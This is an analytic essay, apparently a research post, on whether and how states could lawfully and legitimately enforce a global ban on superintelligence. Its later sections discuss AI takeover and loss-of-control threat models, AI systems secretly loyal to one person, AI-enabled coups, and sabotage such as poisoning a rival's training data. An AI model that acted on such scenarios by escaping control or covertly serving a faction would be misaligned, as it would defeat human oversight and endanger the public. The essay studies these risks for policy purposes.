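A UN Security Council resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could order every government to register large AI clusters and shut down unlicensed ones. But Resolution 1540 is mainly about private groups and does not authorize force. When the Council acted against the governments of North Korea and Iran, it imposed sanctions. It has never authorized force solely to stop a country from developing a weapon.

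Governments have also claimed more authority than the Council gave them. In 1990 the Council authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of the 1991 ceasefire had revived that authorization. The Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences" in November 2002, but Britain could not get enough votes for another resolution.

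Peter Goldsmith, the British government's chief legal adviser, wrote on March 7, 2003, that getting a new Security Council resolution before invading Iraq would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he publicly declared the war lawful without one. Most international lawyers disagreed. After that experience, Russia and China would probably insist that any resolution on AI explicitly rule out force.

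A joint American and Chinese regime would have a legal advantage over a single enforcer. Both governments hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, so they would need to persuade only Russia, Britain and France not to veto action. If either country acted alone, it would also have to persuade the other, its main rival.

### The Security Council session of September 23, 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency, called a meeting on frontier AI in September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which would bring it within the Council's remit. Liberia's ambassador,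 Lewis Brown, took a similar view, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told members they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The proposals were much milder than a ban. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as one against using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents.

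The United States opposed even this much international governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said the country was far ahead of China and would stay there.

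China wanted more global governance of AI, but not by a dominant enforcer. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

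At another Council debate on November 24, Fu said that China opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports. The plan for one state to impose a ban through superior narrow AI comes close to what he described.

China's position would allow a ban adopted by the Security Council itself, though Fu did not propose one. The American position rules one out, at least under Trump. The two governments can still make limited agreements, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal on AI incidents, but either could veto anything stronger in the Council.

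### Necessity and regional action

Without consent, a valid claim of self-defense, or a Security Council resolution, an enforcer might plead *necessity*. This defense excuses a state for breaking a rule when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A well-known example is the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground in international waters off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil after other methods had failed, and no government protested.

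Necessity fits the danger from AI better than self-defense in one way, because it does not require an attacker. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. But the court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for stopping work on the dam, because the danger Hungary feared was too uncertain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They may be right, but a 10% chance is far from the certainty the court required.

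A more basic obstacle is that necessity can't excuse breaches of the most fundamental rules of international law, according to the rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Most lawyers count the ban on aggressive war among those fundamental rules. Bombing a data center in a country that objects is also very different from bombing an abandoned tanker at sea.

A regional organization can't authorize force unless the Security Council agrees. When the United States stopped ships from carrying missiles to Cuba in 1962, it relied on a recommendation from the Organization of American States and argued that the Security Council's failure to object was enough. American lawyers avoided claiming self-defense, partly because the Soviet Union could have made the same claim about American missiles near its own borders. If an enforcer of a ban on general AI keeps general systems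 of its own, it should worry that other countries could likewise claim self-defense against it.

NATO went further in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Russia and China opposed the campaign and the Council never authorized it, but the Council also voted 12 to 3 against a Russian resolution demanding that the bombing stop. An independent commission of experts later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Whether an enforcer could claim that kind of legitimacy is as much a moral question as a legal one. Kosovo is an imperfect precedent because NATO was responding to killings already under way, not to a predicted disaster.

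### Sabotage and seizure

Sabotage over computer networks is easier to defend legally than an air strike, because much of it may not count as force. Lawyers usually judge a cyberattack by its effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, treats operations that destroy or damage objects as uses of force. By that standard, Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges. Some of the experts thought it was also serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran the right to respond with force.

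Secretly corrupting a model's training data would probably fall below that level. It could still be unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state over something it is free to decide for itself. Governments disagree on whether hacking into computers in another country can violate its sovereignty. France has said it can, while Britain has denied that there is a separate rule against violating sovereignty.

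Signing the treaty would matter because a state may respond to a breach of a promise made to it with *countermeasures*, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but do not involve force. If a party to the ban ran a forbidden project, another party could therefore sabotage it, provided that the damage was proportionate. Countermeasures normally require a warning first, which would spoil a secret operation, though there is an exception for urgent cases.

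A country that had never joined the ban would not have broken any promise, so the enforcer would have no right to take countermeasures against it. Staying out would therefore give a government's projects better legal protection, but under the draft the government would lose access to chips.

Seizing chips at sea would require legal authority both to board the ship and to take its cargo. In December 2002 Spanish forces, acting on American intelligence, stopped the So San, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. They could board it because it was flying no flag, but the United States let the ship deliver the missiles because it found no legal authority to seize them. The United States then signed agreements with countries where many ships are registered, such as Liberia and Panama, that made it easier to board those ships. An enforcer could sign similar agreements to intercept smuggled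 chips, but it would depend on the consent of the countries concerned.

### Authority under domestic law

The enforcer also needs authority under its own laws, although a government can't use those laws to excuse a breach of international law. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report military action to Congress within 48 hours, and generally to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have often ordered short campaigns without a vote in Congress, including the June 2025 strikes on Iran. A president could probably order a single raid on a data center under this practice, but decades of enforcement would need lasting support from Congress.

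Congress could also ban superintelligence in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose this in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, known as the "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

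The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would cover many general AI agents as well as systems far beyond human level. If the bill passed, an American government that asked other countries to give up general AI would already have accepted the same limit.

Abroad, Sanders and Casar would rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Their summary of the bill does not mention military force, so a president who wanted to bomb a foreign project would have to find the authority elsewhere.

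## Who has the right to enforce a ban on others

Whether enforcing a ban is legal is a separate question from whether it is right. If Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against a superintelligence project, bombing the project could be illegal and still be justified. If all five permanent members agreed, the Council could lawfully impose a ban that treated poor countries very unfairly.

*Legitimacy* is the right to rule or enforce, as distinct from the power to do so. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines it as the right to make rules and to penalize those who break them. Most people can be wrong about whether an institution has this right.

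A legitimate institution gives people a reason to obey a rule even when they disagree with it, as club members follow rules they accepted when they joined. A government that accepted the enforcer's right might respect a training limit it thought too strict, even if it could probably get away with cheating, whereas one that saw only a threat would obey only while *p* × *s* stayed above its threshold.

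### Countries that never agreed

The consent objection has three premises:

1. Nobody may force a rule on a state that has accepted neither the rule nor the authority of those who made it.
2. Many states would not accept a ban on general AI.
3. The enforcer would force the ban on them anyway.

If all three are true, the enforcer would wrong those states.

The usual reply rejects the first premise. You don't need a neighbor's consent to stop him from burning down the building you both live in. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) sorts dangerous products by how far the harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, it is their own business. If it harms people nearby, as cigarettes do, it is a matter for cities or countries. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence belongs in this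 last group because a data center in Iceland could produce the system that kills everyone. On this view, stopping someone from building it is more like defending people from an attack than governing the builder.

The builder hasn't asked for anyone's consent either. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity as a whole, rather than a race between companies and countries, should decide whether to go beyond AI that people can control. But by the same principle, an enforcer shouldn't decide by itself when to lift the ban.

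Buchanan and Keohane have another reason to doubt the first premise. A dictatorship can't pass on legitimacy it doesn't have, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They add that a weak state's consent to trade rules is hardly voluntary, because staying out would hurt it too much. A ban that denied chips to non-members would have the same problem, so even a long list of signatures would be weak evidence that countries had freely agreed.

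The comparison with defense justifies only part of a ban, though. Someone who stops an arsonist may take away his matches, but doesn't gain the right to search his home for the next thirty years. Scher and colleagues accept part of this, since they want any use of force to stop once the threat is gone. But their plan also includes chip registers, inspections and limits on research, possibly for decades. These measures are much more like governing, so the enforcer would need some authority beyond the right to defend people.

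### When the danger is disputed or the system is modest

Defense justifies enforcing a ban only if the threat is real. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

A small chance of catastrophe does not by itself give anyone the right to enforce the ban. A supporter could argue that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. But nuclear arsenals also carry some chance of killing hundreds of millions of people, and few would say that Brazil may therefore sabotage American missile silos. The calculation also has to include the chance that enforcement starts a war.

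Scher and colleagues describe governments that expect recklessly built superintelligence to be beneficial as simply wrong. The researchers may be right, but a government that disagrees in good faith is more like a driver who honestly believes his brakes work than like someone who means harm. Other people may still stop the car, but they owe the driver more than they would owe someone who meant harm, including an explanation, the gentlest method that works, and compensation if the brakes turn out to be fine.

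The reply is weaker still for a modest general agent. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, with full AGI at or above the top human level in all three. An agent that runs a small company's office could be autonomous and general without being especially intelligent. A ban on general AI agents would cover it, but its harms would fall mostly on its users and the workers it replaced. By Yudkowsky's own scale, customers or national governments should deal with those harms.

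There are two ways to bring modest agents back under the defense argument:

- **They could cause harm abroad.** Yudkowsky thinks Claude Mythos, if misused or out of control, could have taken down the American power grid. This is a reason for international limits on hacking ability, which an office agent might not have.
- **They could lead to superintelligence.** He wants a conservative limit because nobody knows how much further development can safely go. This is a strong reason to stop agents that can do AI research, and a weak one to stop agents that can't.

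A ban on superintelligence therefore has a much better claim to be defensive than a ban on all general AI agents.

### Tools that only the enforcer may keep

According to the equality objection, a safety rule should also bind its enforcers, and a ban is a form of domination if the enforcer keeps tools that it denies to everyone else. The strength of this objection depends on whether the enforcer obeys the ban. An enforcer that did would only have better narrow AI than other countries, although it would use that AI to watch them. If it exempted itself, it would keep the general AI it denied to others, as the nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

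Police officers may carry weapons that other people may not, and this doesn't make gun laws unjust. But police answer to courts and voters, who include the people they police, while Indonesians could not vote out an American or Chinese enforcer of an AI ban. Buchanan and Keohane see this as a general flaw of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens but not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

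An exemption would also ruin the defense argument, because the enforcer's own uncontrolled system would endanger everyone too. Tegmark's "suicide race" argument against Amodei's coalition of democracies leads to a similar conclusion. In *The Hopium Wars*, he expects China to respond to the coalition by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety and lose control to machines. He thinks the result would be closer to permanent tyranny by a machine than to the "eternal 1991" Amodei hoped for, in which democracies kept the upper hand. If he is right, the coalition can't claim to be protecting other countries while it races.

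One commenter on the essay thinks Amodei and Tegmark mainly disagree about which danger is greater. Someone who fears lasting authoritarian rule more than loss of control might accept the risks of a race. Tegmark's case therefore depends on his judgment that nobody is likely to learn to control AGI in time. He supports this with his research group's experience in the field and the lack of any published plan, which is reasonable evidence but not proof.

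His alternative begins with each country setting safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Anyone who wanted to build AGI would first have to give numerical safety guarantees. For comparison, he says regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would have a reason to cooperate in "strong-arming the rest of the world". This is fairer than an exemption because the two strongest countries would accept the rules first, but it would give other countries no more choice.

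### Judging its own case

Most legal systems hold that nobody should judge a dispute in which they have a stake. The enforcer would decide whether a project broke the ban, whether the evidence was good enough and whether peaceful measures had failed. Because it would also gain from shutting down a rival, other countries would have little reason to trust its verdicts. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people need governments partly because they judge badly in their own cases.

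Losing other countries' trust does not necessarily stop an enforcer. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no active nuclear program, The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that even an American consensus for another preventive war would be close to impossible, let alone an international one, and suggested that Iraq might be the last war of its kind. The United States still attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026.

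Supporters of enforcement can reply that no neutral judge is available. If the enforcer had to wait for the Security Council, any permanent member could protect a superintelligence project until it was too late to stop it. Scher and colleagues would let parties act first and have their actions reviewed afterward for abuse of power. That is better than no review, but it would happen only after a bombing. If their Executive Council conducted the review, its unanimity rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

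In an earlier essay, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane argued that preventive war can be justified only within an institution that has suitable rules. They would solve the problem of self-judging by creating an institution that can judge better, which is of little use to an enforcer acting alone.

Yudkowsky would leave less to the enforcer's judgment. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares the ban to taxes, which rest on force but rarely require it because people know that they can pay and be left alone. He wants the force behind a ban to be equally predictable and avoidable. He says that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, the great powers should state plainly that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He argues that vague warnings are dangerous, citing the view that Hitler invaded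 Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness.

After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, he used the same reasoning to argue against private violence. Removing one executive or company would not stop AI, because others would buy the chips and hire the researchers. Only force that applied everywhere could work, and he thinks only states can supply it.

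A clear limit on training would reduce the enforcer's discretion, though the enforcer would still decide whether someone had exceeded it. Predictable laws can also be unjust, as Yudkowsky admits, giving the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest. One commenter objected that states are often capricious. The commenter also argued that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament followed norms that the king had broken, not because it was part of the state.

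His claim that the force would be universal has a more serious problem. North Korea has about 50 nuclear weapons by his count, but the United States and China have far more, and nobody could safely make the same threat to them. Buchanan and Keohane count a milder case of unequal treatment against the legitimacy of the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s regularly relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

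### Costs for countries that did not create the danger

The last objection is that those who create a danger should bear the burden of removing it. American and Chinese companies have trained most of the leading models, but a ban would also require other countries to give up general AI, open their data centers to inspectors and accept the risk of a war over enforcement.

Supporters can reply that the ban would protect these countries too, and that they would lose little. Tegmark thinks AI tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, including better medicine and safer roads. That was easier to believe in 2024, before general models improved so much at coding and hacking.

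A better reply is that the objection is about who should pay. A poor country that did not cause the danger would still have no right to build a superintelligence, because it would then be creating the danger itself. But it would have a good claim to compensation. Buchanan and Keohane note that people care whether an environmental agreement shares its costs fairly as well as whether it reduces pollution. The leading AI countries could answer much of this complaint by, for example, paying for inspections and sharing their medical tools.

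### Three enforcers under Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy. They think that the consent of states is not enough, that the consent of democracies is important but also not enough, and that a worldwide democracy is impossible for now. Their own "Complex Standard" has three parts:

1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
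2. The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and behaves consistently with its stated goals and procedures.
3. It produces reliable information, lets outsiders examine its work, and can change both its goals and the people it answers to.

An institution doesn't need a perfect score. The more of the second part it satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim. Applied roughly to three possible enforcers, the standard gives these results:

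| Criterion | One state alone | Coalition of democracies | United States and China jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of democracies | Its own voters at most | Strong among members | One democracy at first, more if others join |
| Respect for basic rights | Depends on one government | Members' courts and press would help | Depends on two governments, one of them authoritarian |
| Benefit compared with alternatives | Low if nuclear rivals refuse | Low if China refuses | Highest, because both leaders in AI would stop |
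| Consistency with stated goals | Fails if it exempts itself | Fails if members race to build general AI | Same limits for both, but each can block inspections at home |
| Scrutiny and revision | Poor, because its best tools are secret | Fair, through legislatures, journalists and campaigners | Limited, because changes need both governments' approval |

None of them does well on every criterion. The coalition has the best claim on consent and the joint council on benefit, while the single state is weakest overall. Its secrecy would especially weaken its claim. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which leads buyers to assume the worst.

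"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which rarely use force. An enforcer that could bomb people should probably have to meet a higher standard. The paper also warns against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A lead in narrow AI would not by itself give the leader a duty to enforce the ban.

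They allow that an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two of the criteria in the second part if there were no feasible alternative, if going without it would be "sufficiently grim", and if it had the means and the will to correct its faults. Human extinction is grim enough. But a single state could not claim that there was no alternative while a joint regime was still possible, and its excuse would be even weaker if it had blocked that regime itself. The American government that rejected global governance of AI in September 2026 would be in that position if it later imposed a ban alone.

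### Plans to act alone

A plan to impose safety by force can do harm before anyone carries it out. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues against the view that the first company to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project, for instance by hacking its rivals or destroying their chips with tiny robots. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agreed that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and he thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

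A company that planned to enforce a ban on others would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and its employees would distrust one another more as it grew. Once it had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors, fearing for their property and even their safety, would race harder and take more risks.

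States mostly avoid the hiring problem that companies face, because their armies and intelligence services recruit people for hostile work all the time. But the fear and the racing remain, and they are more dangerous when the rivals have nuclear weapons.

Critch suggested that developers instead show surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate AI. One commenter replied that people favor acting alone because they don't expect the United Nations to be persuaded, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The Security Council's meeting in September 2026 partly supports each side, because governments discussed the danger but the United States refused any global structure to control it.

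In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was a more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind these devices, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than his own talk of burning all the world's AI chips only because it was vaguer. Sharing the work would probably reduce fear among those who took part, but it would not answer the objection that those who refused had not consented.

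In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares (2022) argues that a few people may have to prevent a catastrophe because society isn't doing so. His condition is that they then give the power back and leave the larger decisions to a process that allows moral progress. He argues that fixing today's values forever would be as tragic as if the Romans had fixed theirs. A commenter answered that no such process is neutral, because whoever designs it must decide whose values count and how.

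Soares was fairly confident that the group would keep its side of the bargain, because he thought anyone competent and sane enough to align a superintelligence would probably also want to avoid imposing their own values on the future. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a state that leads in narrow AI, because a government can build the world's best surveillance tools while intending to keep the power they bring.

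## How an enforcer could abuse its position

To enforce a ban, a state would have to monitor other countries' laboratories, decide which research is forbidden and stop anyone who continued it. It could also use these powers for other purposes. Turchin, who proposed the AI Police, thought a state that took over the world with narrow AI would probably have nationalist or sectarian motives. He expected it to start controlling other people's AI only afterward, once the technology's power was obvious.

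An enforcer that started with good intentions could still abuse its position. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the culprits want only modest power at first. One possible motive is the belief that a global catastrophe will follow unless the group takes control, and officials enforcing a ban on superintelligence would already hold a similar belief.

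### Surveillance that finds new targets

Software that flags AI researchers who have stopped publishing and changed jobs could flag journalists or opposition organizers if the operator simply changed the list of names. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, including monitoring training and tracking researchers. They expect the research restrictions to affect few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work.

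The list might grow. If forbidden research continued in secret and algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a single H100 could do the work of the largest unmonitored cluster after about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually follow. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The enforcer would then have to either accept a weaker ban or monitor people at home.

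American foreign surveillance is a documented case of surveillance being used beyond its purpose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The NSA also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search part of the collection. In an opinion the government released in May 2023, the court that supervises the program said FBI staff had improperly searched for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. The analyst who ran the donor search said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but government lawyers found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms.

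Nobody had to plan this abuse; it only took staff with a huge database and a loose idea of what counted as a foreign threat. Americans found out about it because judges supervise how the FBI treats Americans. An enforcer would mostly be watching foreigners, who have much weaker protection.

The best measurements of how such tools serve a government come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares reports of 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. One police contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system covering at least 30 million people. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this AI in the next quarter.

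It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside officials' control. They ran a statistical procedure to find the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, then checked whether weather that favored protests had less effect on unrest where police already had more AI.

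A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, and the same increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

The estimates are fairly imprecise, and police purchases were not random as the weather was. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. But facial recognition is a narrow tool that the proposed bans would leave legal, and it seems to have helped local governments prevent protests. Firms that won police contracts after unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so an enforcer's suppliers might well sell similar tools to other governments.

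### Banning a competitor's research

An enforcer that defined forbidden research could also decide which foreign companies get to compete. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, when a company applied to train a medium-sized model, inspectors would check that the work used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. An enforcer could approve its own companies' medical models in a week and take a year to approve a competitor's, or leave the competitor's best method off the list. Its inspectors could also pass on trade secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their plan.

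Each of these decisions could have a plausible safety reason. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies could cite national security when lobbying for restrictions on their competitors.

Scher and colleagues would also extend the restrictions to new approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. This makes sense, but someone would have to predict where unfamiliar research will lead, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a prediction was dishonest. A ban on general AI agents would leave even more room for abuse, because generality is a matter of degree and many useful products already plan and act on their own to some extent.

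### Conquest, blackmail and a world without rivals

An enforcer that exempted itself from the ban could use its general systems against countries that had given up theirs. Narrow tools could do some of the same damage. Turchin's list of ways to gain a decisive lead includes learning all of an enemy's secrets, blackmailing its leaders, hiding switches in its infrastructure and cornering it with false-flag operations. In his plan these are steps toward a ban, but a government could also use them to win territory or a trade concession.

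Secret access to computer networks is a poor basis for public threats but works much better for private blackmail. An enforcer could show a minister his own bank records without revealing how it got them.

An aggressor could also use the ban as an excuse. It could accuse a government of running a covert project and refuse to show the evidence, saying it had to protect its sources. The American claims about Iraq's aluminum tubes were apparently an honest mistake, but other governments would find it hard to tell such a mistake from a lie.

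Turchin worried about corrupt officials as well as ambitious states. He described a "mafia state" in which officials take risks, keep the profits and leave the public with the losses. He thought such a state would make poor strategic decisions because it would focus on survival and quick profit. This makes it more likely that the state would overrate its lead and start a world war, which was his other fear. Officials who depend on a leader's favor are unlikely to tell him that the lead is smaller than he thinks.

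If the takeover succeeded, nobody outside could correct the winner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single highest decision-making agency a *singleton*. His definition, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), requires that the agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races, but he has also listed a repressive world government as an existential risk, the same category as human extinction.

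An enforcer could police AI and leave everything else alone, so it need not become a singleton. But its surveillance would also reveal other threats to its position, such as a new weapon or a hostile alliance, and it would be tempted to stop those too. Turchin added that people who fought such a government might turn to catastrophic terrorism, which would give the government a reason to watch everyone more closely.

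### Capture from inside

An enforcing state might behave well until a faction took it over. Davidson and colleagues report more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though few in mature democracies. Only sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene.

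Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep powerful abilities, such as hacking, to themselves.

"AI-Enabled Coups" warns that a small group could seize power with AI that is loyal only to them or that only they can use. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts, so its argument applies only partly to narrow tools. A program that reads satellite images can't be loyal to anyone. Exclusive access is a danger with narrow tools too, because an enforcer would hide its best ones so that covert projects couldn't learn to evade them. Few people, even in its own government, would know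 what the tools could do or whom the enforcer was watching. An intelligence chief who could read the messages of every general and judge would know who was likely to resist a coup and what might embarrass them.

In a democracy, an elected leader may be more dangerous than a general. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a head of state puts all leading AI work under one agency, citing national security. He monitors the public and takes his opponents to court. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

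Narrow tools could already help with the court cases. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and software that found every tax error or permit violation would let a leader choose whom to pursue.

A ban would make emergency powers easier to claim and harder to end, because the danger that justified it might last for decades. Egypt's government declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept it until 2012. In 2001 the US Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and presidents later relied on that authorization to fight the Islamic State, even though that group was by then at war with al-Qaeda.

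Officials whose budgets and powers depended on the danger from general AI would probably help judge whether alignment research had advanced far enough to lift the ban. They might be right to say it hadn't, so outsiders could not treat a long emergency as proof of abuse.

### Whether human operators would refuse

One argument for narrow tools is that they still need many people to run them, and those people can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues say that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. In October 1973, for example, Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

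An abuse is more likely to stay hidden when the enforcer has fewer operators. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 90% with ten operators, about 37% with 100, and almost zero with 1,000.

Real operators are not independent, because governments choose them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, yet it spied on the population for decades. Turchin cited the Stasi to argue that totalitarian states could dominate people before they had computers. The Chinese police forces that Beraja and colleagues studied also employed many people who could in principle have refused.

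Operators also can't object to an abuse unless they know they are part of it. An analyst who reports that a building uses a suspicious amount of electricity may not know that it belongs to an opposition newspaper. And people who would never act against their fellow citizens may be willing to act against foreigners, who would be most of an enforcer's targets.

People and companies that refuse to take part may be easy to replace, as Google was when it left Project Maven and Palantir took over. Some operators also misuse these systems on their own initiative. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 cases in about ten years in which staff had deliberately misused its interception systems. One employee looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

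Automation weakens this check by reducing the number of people involved. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. How far this could go depends on the task:

| Task | People needed with narrow tools | What more general AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Few, because software matches faces and flags buildings | Little, because software already does most of it |
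| Choosing whom to investigate | Analysts who read the files | Agents could read the files and write the case |
| Breaking into networks | Skilled hackers | One official could direct many agents |
| Arrests, seizures and attacks | Police and soldiers | Autonomous weapons and robots could replace many of them |

Narrow AI tools leave people in charge of the most violent step of enforcement but replace many of the people involved in earlier steps, where abuse is hardest to see. An enforcer may be able to blackmail people or prosecute them selectively without using soldiers.

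If the enforcer also obeyed the ban, that would help keep what the last column of the table describes hypothetical. This is an advantage of staying narrow that an exempt enforcer would lose. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anybody who seized power with advanced AI would have to trust the AI, since they couldn't easily use people to control it. The plotters might then lose power to their own system. A plotter with narrow tools would avoid that risk but need more human accomplices.

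### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan is authoritarian by comparing it with the alternative. If a private company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, they think "perhaps 1-10 individuals" could end up in charge of the most powerful technology ever made, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. A ban would give governments time to build institutions first.

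MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. They propose spreading data centers across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That conflicts with a ban, which is easier to enforce when the chips are in a few monitored places.

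Amadori and colleagues survey expert opinion and describe a view in which the winner of an AI race uses superintelligence to stop every other AI program by threats or force. They add that whoever controlled the system could then overthrow the winner's own government in a "snap coup". On this view, a race would still end with one power enforcing a ban, and with far stronger tools than a narrow AI enforcer would have. If that is the likely alternative, Scher and colleagues' reply is convincing.

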